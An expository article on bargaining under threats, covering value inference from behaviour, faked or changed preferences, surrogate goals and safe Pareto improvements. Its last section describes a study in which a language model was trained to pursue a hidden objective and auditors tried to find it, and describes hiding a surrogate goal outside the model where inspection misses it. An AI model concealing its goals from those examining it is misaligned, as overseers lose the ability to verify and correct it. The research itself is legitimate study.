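
A threatener can also study what the target did before any threat. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of losing an asset to ordinary thieves, and a guard who costs 5 a year would reduce this to 2%. The guard prevents an average yearly loss of 8% of the asset's value, so he is worth hiring if the asset is worth more than 62.5. In the two-value example, a company with a loss of 100 hires the guard and one with a loss of 40 does not. A threatener who knows these figures, and whom the guard could not stop, can therefore tell which loss the company faces by checking whether it has a guard.

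The company with a loss of 100 can fake indifference only by leaving the asset unguarded. It saves the guard's wages but loses 8 more a year to thieves on average, so the pretence costs it 3 a year. If the threatener then demands 40 instead of 100, the company saves 60. The pretence is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a threat is above 5% a year and not too many other high-loss companies do the same. If more than two thirds of the high-loss companies leave their assets unguarded, they make up over 40% of all unguarded companies, and the threatener does better to demand 100 from every unguarded company.

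A company can also hide which of two assets matters more by guarding both. Suppose it values one at 100 and the other at 40, and each faces the same risk from thieves. Leaving both unguarded costs it 3 a year more than guarding only the more valuable one. Guarding both costs only 1.8 more, because the second guard costs 5 but prevents losses of 3.2, so it is the cheaper way to hide the difference. If the second asset were worthless, guarding it would cost the full 5, and leaving both unguarded would be cheaper.

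Gan and colleagues remark that defenders rarely consider a site so worthless that they leave it unprotected, and rarely have enough resources to protect one completely. If so, a threatener learns more by comparing how well the target protects different things than by checking whether it protects them at all.

Other spending gives similar clues. Someone who pays 60 for a painting values it at 60 or more, and someone who turns down an offer of 90 values it at 90 or more, but neither choice shows an upper limit. An insurance policy may state a figure, but it is usually the cost of replacing the item. A family might insure a box of old photographs for almost nothing and still pay thousands to get it back.

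A target's spending before a threat is often better evidence of its values than anything it does afterwards, because it had less reason to mislead anyone then. A company that removes its guards the day after a threat is unlikely to convince the threatener that it never cared about what they were guarding. A company that expects threats can start pretending earlier, but it then has to bear the cost of the pretence for years, perhaps for a threat that never comes.

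### Why many values fit the same choices

Even a complete record of what the target has done may not reveal its values. Computer scientists have studied this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is maximizing. A reward function is a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for the agent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identify degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even indifference to everything fits any behaviour, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one act to another.

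More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward function remains uncertain even if the observer has perfect information about the agent's optimal behaviour. They show that if the agent's choices include some randomness, the observer can learn more by seeing the same agent in sufficiently different surroundings, or when it discounts the future at two different rates.

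The guard prevents an average yearly loss of 8% of the asset's value, so a company that hires him for 5 a year must value the asset at more than 62.5. That value could be 70 or 7,000, but if the company dismisses him when his wages rise to 7, it must be less than 87.5. Similarly, a company that refuses to buy a lock that would last twenty years may care little about the asset or about what happens in twenty years. Watching how it acts when it puts more weight on the future could show which explanation is right.

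A threatener only needs to know how much money the target would give up to avoid one particular harm, not the target's whole reward function. It may learn enough from seeing the target pay to prevent that harm. The amount is harder to infer when the harm is unlike anything in the target's past. For example, a company's heavy spending on protecting its stock from thieves does not show what it would pay to keep its directors' emails private. Two sets of values could both fit all its past spending and still imply very different amounts.

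So far the target has always acted in its own interest. If it can make mistakes, the threatener also has to separate its values from its errors. Suppose a company has an asset worth 100 but thinks the chance of theft is 1% a year, when it is really 10%, and that a guard would reduce it to 0.2%. On these estimates, a guard is worth hiring only if the asset is worth more than 625, so the company leaves it unguarded. A threatener who assumes that the company knows the risks concludes that the asset is worth less than 62.5 and might demand 40, misled by the mistake as effectively as by a deliberate pretence.

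Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation of a target's behaviour is not enough to infer its values. A company that cares little and judges risks well may behave exactly like one that cares a great deal and judges them badly, and neither explanation is obviously simpler. To choose between them, the threatener needs other information, such as what the company believed about the risk or how similar companies behave.

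Some assumptions of this kind are very safe. A kidnapper can assume that parents want their child back without studying the family's spending, and a few careless habits on the parents' part will not persuade him otherwise.

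## Changing one's values instead of faking them

A target that cannot hide its values might change them, and could then act on the new ones without pretending. By contrast, the bet made by Schelling's house buyer and an insurance policy that attackers can read change what a refusal costs, but not what the target wants.

### Why the threatener has to see the change

Suppose, as in the example with ten threateners, that a threatener spends 15 on preparing a threat and demands 30 from a target that would lose 50 by refusing. The target pays. Now suppose the target comes to hate giving in so much that paying 30 feels like losing 55, so it would refuse. If the threatener can see this change, it makes no threat and the target saves 30. Otherwise it makes the threat anyway, and the target loses 50 instead of 30. If the hatred itself isn't counted as a loss, the change benefits the target only if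 the threatener notices it more than 40% of the time.

Economists study such changes by imagining a population whose members meet at random to play a game. Each member acts on its own preferences, but a separate set of payoffs determines whose preferences become more common. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that if players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out waste such as a carried-out threat. If they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action.

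The reason, according to the lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution*, is that visible preferences help a player by changing what its opponents do. If opponents treat everyone alike, the player who does best is the one whose preferences lead to actions closest to those that maximize its payoff. In the example, a threatener who cannot see the hatred makes the same demand of every target, and a target that pays ends up 20 ahead.

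Katz studied a related problem in 1991, where a player hires an agent on terms that the other side cannot observe. A company might promise its negotiator a large bonus for paying no ransom. If the criminals demanding it can read the contract, they expect a refusal. Otherwise the contract cannot affect their demand, so the company does best to give the negotiator its own incentives. Showing them the contract is not enough if the company could cancel it with a second, secret one.

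Preferences need not be perfectly visible for these results to hold. Dekel and colleagues find that, when players do not randomize, their conclusions still hold if players almost always or almost never see each other's preferences, though even slight visibility can upset a wasteful equilibrium. Suppose everyone follows a convention worth 1 to each player when another would be worth 2. Newcomers who use the better convention only when they recognise each other gain in those meetings and lose nothing in the rest. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, study how the mix of preferences in a population changes over time, and show that their method also works when players see preferences imperfectly. One of their applications is overconfidence. A target that visibly overrated its ability to survive an attack would refuse demands that a more realistic target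 would meet.

These models describe traits that spread through a population. Few families ever face a kidnapper, so the models do not predict that targets will evolve to be stubborn. The argument about visibility still applies to a single target, but it also gives the target a reason to fake stubbornness. A target that only appears to hate giving in deters the same threats, and it can still pay 30 instead of losing 50 if a threat comes anyway.

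### Deflecting threats to a platinum sphere

A surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless, whereas a hatred of giving in is meant to prevent them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 post. In Baumann's example of Alice, Bob and the platinum sphere, Alice ideally responds to a threat to make the sphere exactly as she would have responded to a death threat. Bob then gets as much money from her as before, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and nobody dies.

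The new goal should not interfere with the rest of Alice's life, so Baumann chose an object rare enough that she would never otherwise have to think about it. He also suggests a dormant goal in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. With this goal, Alice would care about the sphere only if someone created it to carry out a threat. She would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which he thinks is quite difficult.

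People can rarely choose their values like this. Baumann speculates that a society might teach its next generation an arbitrary goal, and that outrage at the burning of flags or holy books might already be a kind of surrogate goal, though he calls this debatable. He thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems, which developers could give a surrogate goal from the start.

What happens to Alice depends on whether she has changed her values and whether Bob believes she has. Suppose, as in the even-spread example, that her loss from the original harm is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and Bob demands 50. He threatens her with the sphere if he is sure she minds it as much as the original harm. Alice's losses in the table are measured by her original values.

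| Average results | Bob believes she has changed | Bob does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has changed | Alice loses 25, Bob gets 25 | Alice loses 37.5, Bob gets 25 |
| Alice has not changed | Alice loses 0, Bob gets 0 | Alice loses 37.5, Bob gets 25 |

If Alice has changed and Bob believes it, she pays half the time and loses nothing when she refuses. This saves her the 12.5 she would otherwise lose on average when Bob carried out his threats. If she has changed but Bob thinks she is faking, he threatens her life. She still has her old goals as well as the new one, so she responds as she would have before and is no worse off.

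If Alice has not changed her values but Bob believes she has, he threatens the sphere and she ignores him. If he sees through the pretence, the result is the same as if she had not pretended. Pretending is therefore at least as good for Alice as changing, whatever Bob believes. Even if Bob were certain to believe in a real change, pretending would be better for her as long as it fooled him more than a third of the time.

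Bob can work this out too. A death threat brings him 25 on average whether or not Alice has changed, while a sphere threat brings him 25 only if she has. If both threats cost him the same, the death threat is better for him if he has any doubt that she has changed. If the sphere threat cost him 5 less, he would choose it once he was more than 80% sure that her new goal was real. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests compensating threateners for this risk. For example, with a cost ratio of 1.2, Alice would be as likely to give in to a sphere threat that would cost Bob 50 to carry out as to an equally credible death threat that would cost him 60.

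Once Alice minds the sphere, she has a reason to keep this secret, because Bob could use the information to threaten her. Baumann concludes that it is easier to publicise the change before making it. But Alice could make the same announcement without intending to change.

### The cost of an attractive surrogate

Even if Bob believes in the surrogate goal, he may have private reasons to prefer the original target. If the surrogate is a platinum sphere, for example, he may have no way to buy platinum. Suppose his private advantage from threatening the original target instead of the surrogate is equally likely to be any number from −20 to 20. If the two targets are equally attractive on average, he threatens the surrogate only half the time. If Alice chooses a surrogate that is 10 more attractive on average, she deflects 75% of threats, and with a margin of 20 she deflects them all.

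Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models how much such a margin raises the payment. He assumes that the two sides agree on the payment that maximizes the product of their gains compared with a breakdown in talks, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution. If Bob is sure to carry out his threat when talks fail, at a loss of 80 to Alice and 20 to himself, she pays half the difference, or 30. If he would lose only 10 by carrying out the threat against the surrogate, a breakdown is less bad for him and she pays 35. The payment rises by half of what Bob saves by threatening the surrogate.

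The table applies this model to the three margins. It assumes that threats are fully credible in bargaining and that Bob has a 10% chance of carrying one out.

| Margin | Threats deflected | Average rise in payment | Average harm avoided, original harm of 80 | Average harm avoided, original harm of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 75% | 5.6 | 6 | 30 |
| 20 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 40 |

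With an original harm of 80, a margin of 20 loses Alice more than it saves her, and having no margin is the best of the three options. With a harm of 400, the largest margin is best. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats that would be very bad if carried out, even if few are carried out.

In Baumann's example, Bob's costs follow bell curves, so no margin deflects every threat. Baumann concludes that in some cases no surrogate goal may be worth adopting, but his formulas do not quite imply this. If the surrogate were so unattractive that Bob rarely chose it, he would usually save very little when he did. Alice's payment would therefore barely rise, but if he carried out the threat, she would avoid the entire harm. She would always gain something, though perhaps not enough to justify the trouble of changing her values.

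Alice can also reduce the cost by choosing a surrogate that resembles the original target, so that whatever makes one easier to threaten also makes the other easier to threaten. If Bob's hidden advantage ranged only from −5 to 5, a margin of 5 would deflect every threat and raise the average payment by just 2.5. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) choose a surrogate with this in mind in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Instead of threatening to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business, the threatener can threaten to burn $100. The two threats cost the same, although a competitor might win customers with the advertisements but not by burning money.

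A surrogate goal can fail to deflect threats from Alice's life if other people also value her life. Suppose Alice and two relatives would each pay 20 to keep her alive, so that a death threat could bring Bob 60. If all three adopt different surrogate goals, a threat against any one of them brings him only 20, and he goes back to threatening her life. They could avoid this by adopting the same surrogate. But Baumann notes that each person may prefer an unusual one, because fewer threats would then affect them.

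### A goal that nobody sees at work

A real surrogate goal can be as hard to believe in as a faked one if it never interferes with anything, because Alice's behaviour then shows no sign of it. A dormant goal gives Bob even less evidence. Baumann suggests that an agent might devote some resources to its surrogate goal to make it believable.

Alice is unlikely to convince Bob that her values have changed just by spending on a display. In the example with a demand of 50, being believed saves her 12.5 on average if she has really changed and 37.5 if she is pretending, so she would be willing to spend more if she were pretending. Bob needs some way to examine her values directly.

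Bob also needs to know that Alice's new values will last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the new values would be unstable. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* reports his argument that Alice now has the same problem with spheres that she once had with death threats. She could adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, or simply drop her aversion to spheres. If Bob expected either, he would have little reason to threaten her with spheres.

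Baumann replies that Alice could commit herself not to change again, for example by caring about keeping her new values for their own sake. He admits that an outright ban might also block changes she had good reasons to make, but he does not think the problem is insurmountable. He adds that it may not arise for an agent that uses updateless decision theory, which tells the agent to follow whatever policy would have been best to choose in advance. Such an agent takes sphere threats seriously, without changing its original goals, if doing so is part of the best policy for those goals.

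A commenter on the post proposed giving Alice the surrogate goal of preventing something that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent. Alice could then act on the goal even if nobody threatened her, so she would have less reason to remove it. Bob could also watch her act on it, which might make the goal more credible. Another comment warned that an agent with a rule against changing one goal may find a way around the rule, such as changing how it makes decisions.

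### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Parties may struggle to agree on one if they disagree about what would have happened without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that avoid this problem. In their setting, each player has a representative who plays the game for them. New instructions to the representatives are a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the old instructions, however the representatives play.

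In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil, and each has a commission decide whether to claim it. Under the old instructions, a commission can send an army to claim the desert or use the army only for defence. If both claim it, they fight a war, with a payoff of −3 for each country. Under the new instructions, a commission raises no army and can claim the desert only by sending the country's leader. It must also treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as the war. Each pair of payoffs in the table gives Aliceland's first.

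| Who claims the desert | Payoffs under the old instructions | Payoffs the commissions act on under the new ones | What the countries really get under the new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should claim the desert just as often. If each claims it a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in 16, and each country gains 0.25 on average from the new instructions. Neither country can lose from the new instructions, so they can agree to them without knowing this figure.

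This conclusion assumes that representatives never choose an action that is worse than an alternative, whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption may fail if a commission makes bolder claims because it remembers that the clash is harmless. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries could pay their commissions according to the payoffs in the instructions, which would make a clash costly for the commissions.

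Each country must also be able to see the other's instructions and know that they are binding. Each side's instructions must take effect only if the other side gives matching ones, since a country with an army would get 5 against an unarmed neighbour, which would get −5. A surrogate goal requires less of the threatener. Bob does not have to bind himself to anything, because he will threaten the sphere if that is slightly better for him, but he must verify that Alice will respond to that threat as she would have to the original one.

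*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. The programs first compute what would happen if both followed their default plans. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. In one example, two assistants are arranging a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both insist on their favourite slot, they don't meet and both get nothing, but programs that renegotiate can settle on the third slot.

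DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players are willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee each player its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 here. One assumption is that players do not expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The players must also be able to read each other's code precisely, which the researchers call an idealization.

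An arrangement that makes failed bargaining less harmful can encourage higher demands. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that would demand 50% of a disputed resource if it knew the other side would not take part in such an arrangement, but demands 60% because it expects the other side to do so. The other side may then refuse to take part. To rule out such an increase, the other side would have to verify both what the agent demands and what it would have demanded if it had expected a refusal. Alice has a similar temptation. If she decides which demands to refuse before she minds the sphere, knowing that later threats will be aimed at it, she will want to refuse them all. It may therefore be important that she adopts the surrogate goal, and so comes to mind the sphere, before she settles her bargaining policy.

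Some arrangements do not require anyone to inspect the other side's values. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that the parties can check after the game. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have the players commit to act on the result of a game, then play that game on paper. Their example is a version of Chicken in which each side wants to dare while the other swerves, but gets −9 if both dare.

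In the paper version, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve". If both write "dare", they commit to a lottery in which they both dare for real with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each gets −2 on average. An additional action and payments between the players change the other outcomes in proportion. A player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, and the other gets 3 instead of 1. In randomly generated games, allowing payments makes safe Pareto improvements much more common. The players can check the papers, the lottery and the payments, but a kidnapper and a family would still find it hard to bind each other to the result.

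### Making an AI system's goals visible

Baumann hopes that credibility will be easier to achieve with advanced AI, because a threatener might run a faithful simulation of the target or because developers might make an AI system's goals transparent to everyone. A test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) suggests how much access a threatener might need. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internal parameters and training data. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. A threatener would usually have only the fourth team's level of access unless the target gave it more. Even with more access, it would have to establish how much the system minded each of two harms, which is harder than finding one planted objective.

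Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models can treat a surrogate threat, in this case a threat to burn money, like an equally costly ordinary threat. Instructing a model to do so worked poorly. Further training and a three-step procedure both worked much better. In the three-step procedure, a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and then responds to the translation without seeing the original, because a model that knows no real harm will follow may be less willing to give in. This procedure had the fewest side effects. The researchers did the training in 2024 on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and they did not test whether a threatener would trust the result. Since the three-step procedure puts the surrogate goal in the surrounding software, a threatener who examined only the model would not find it.

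If a threatener could read all of a target's goals, the target could not misrepresent any of them. In the even-spread example, the target would then lose 50 on average, compared with 37.5 if its loss were hidden and 25 if it also had a surrogate goal that the threatener trusted. The target therefore wants to prove that it treats the two harms alike without revealing how much it minds either. It might do this by showing the code for its strategy while keeping its private information separate, as DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed for conditional disclosure.

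Transparency can also help the threatener make threats. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, warn that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. A threatener that let others inspect its code might be able to prove that it would carry out its threat if the target refused, so the target could no longer dismiss the threat as a bluff.
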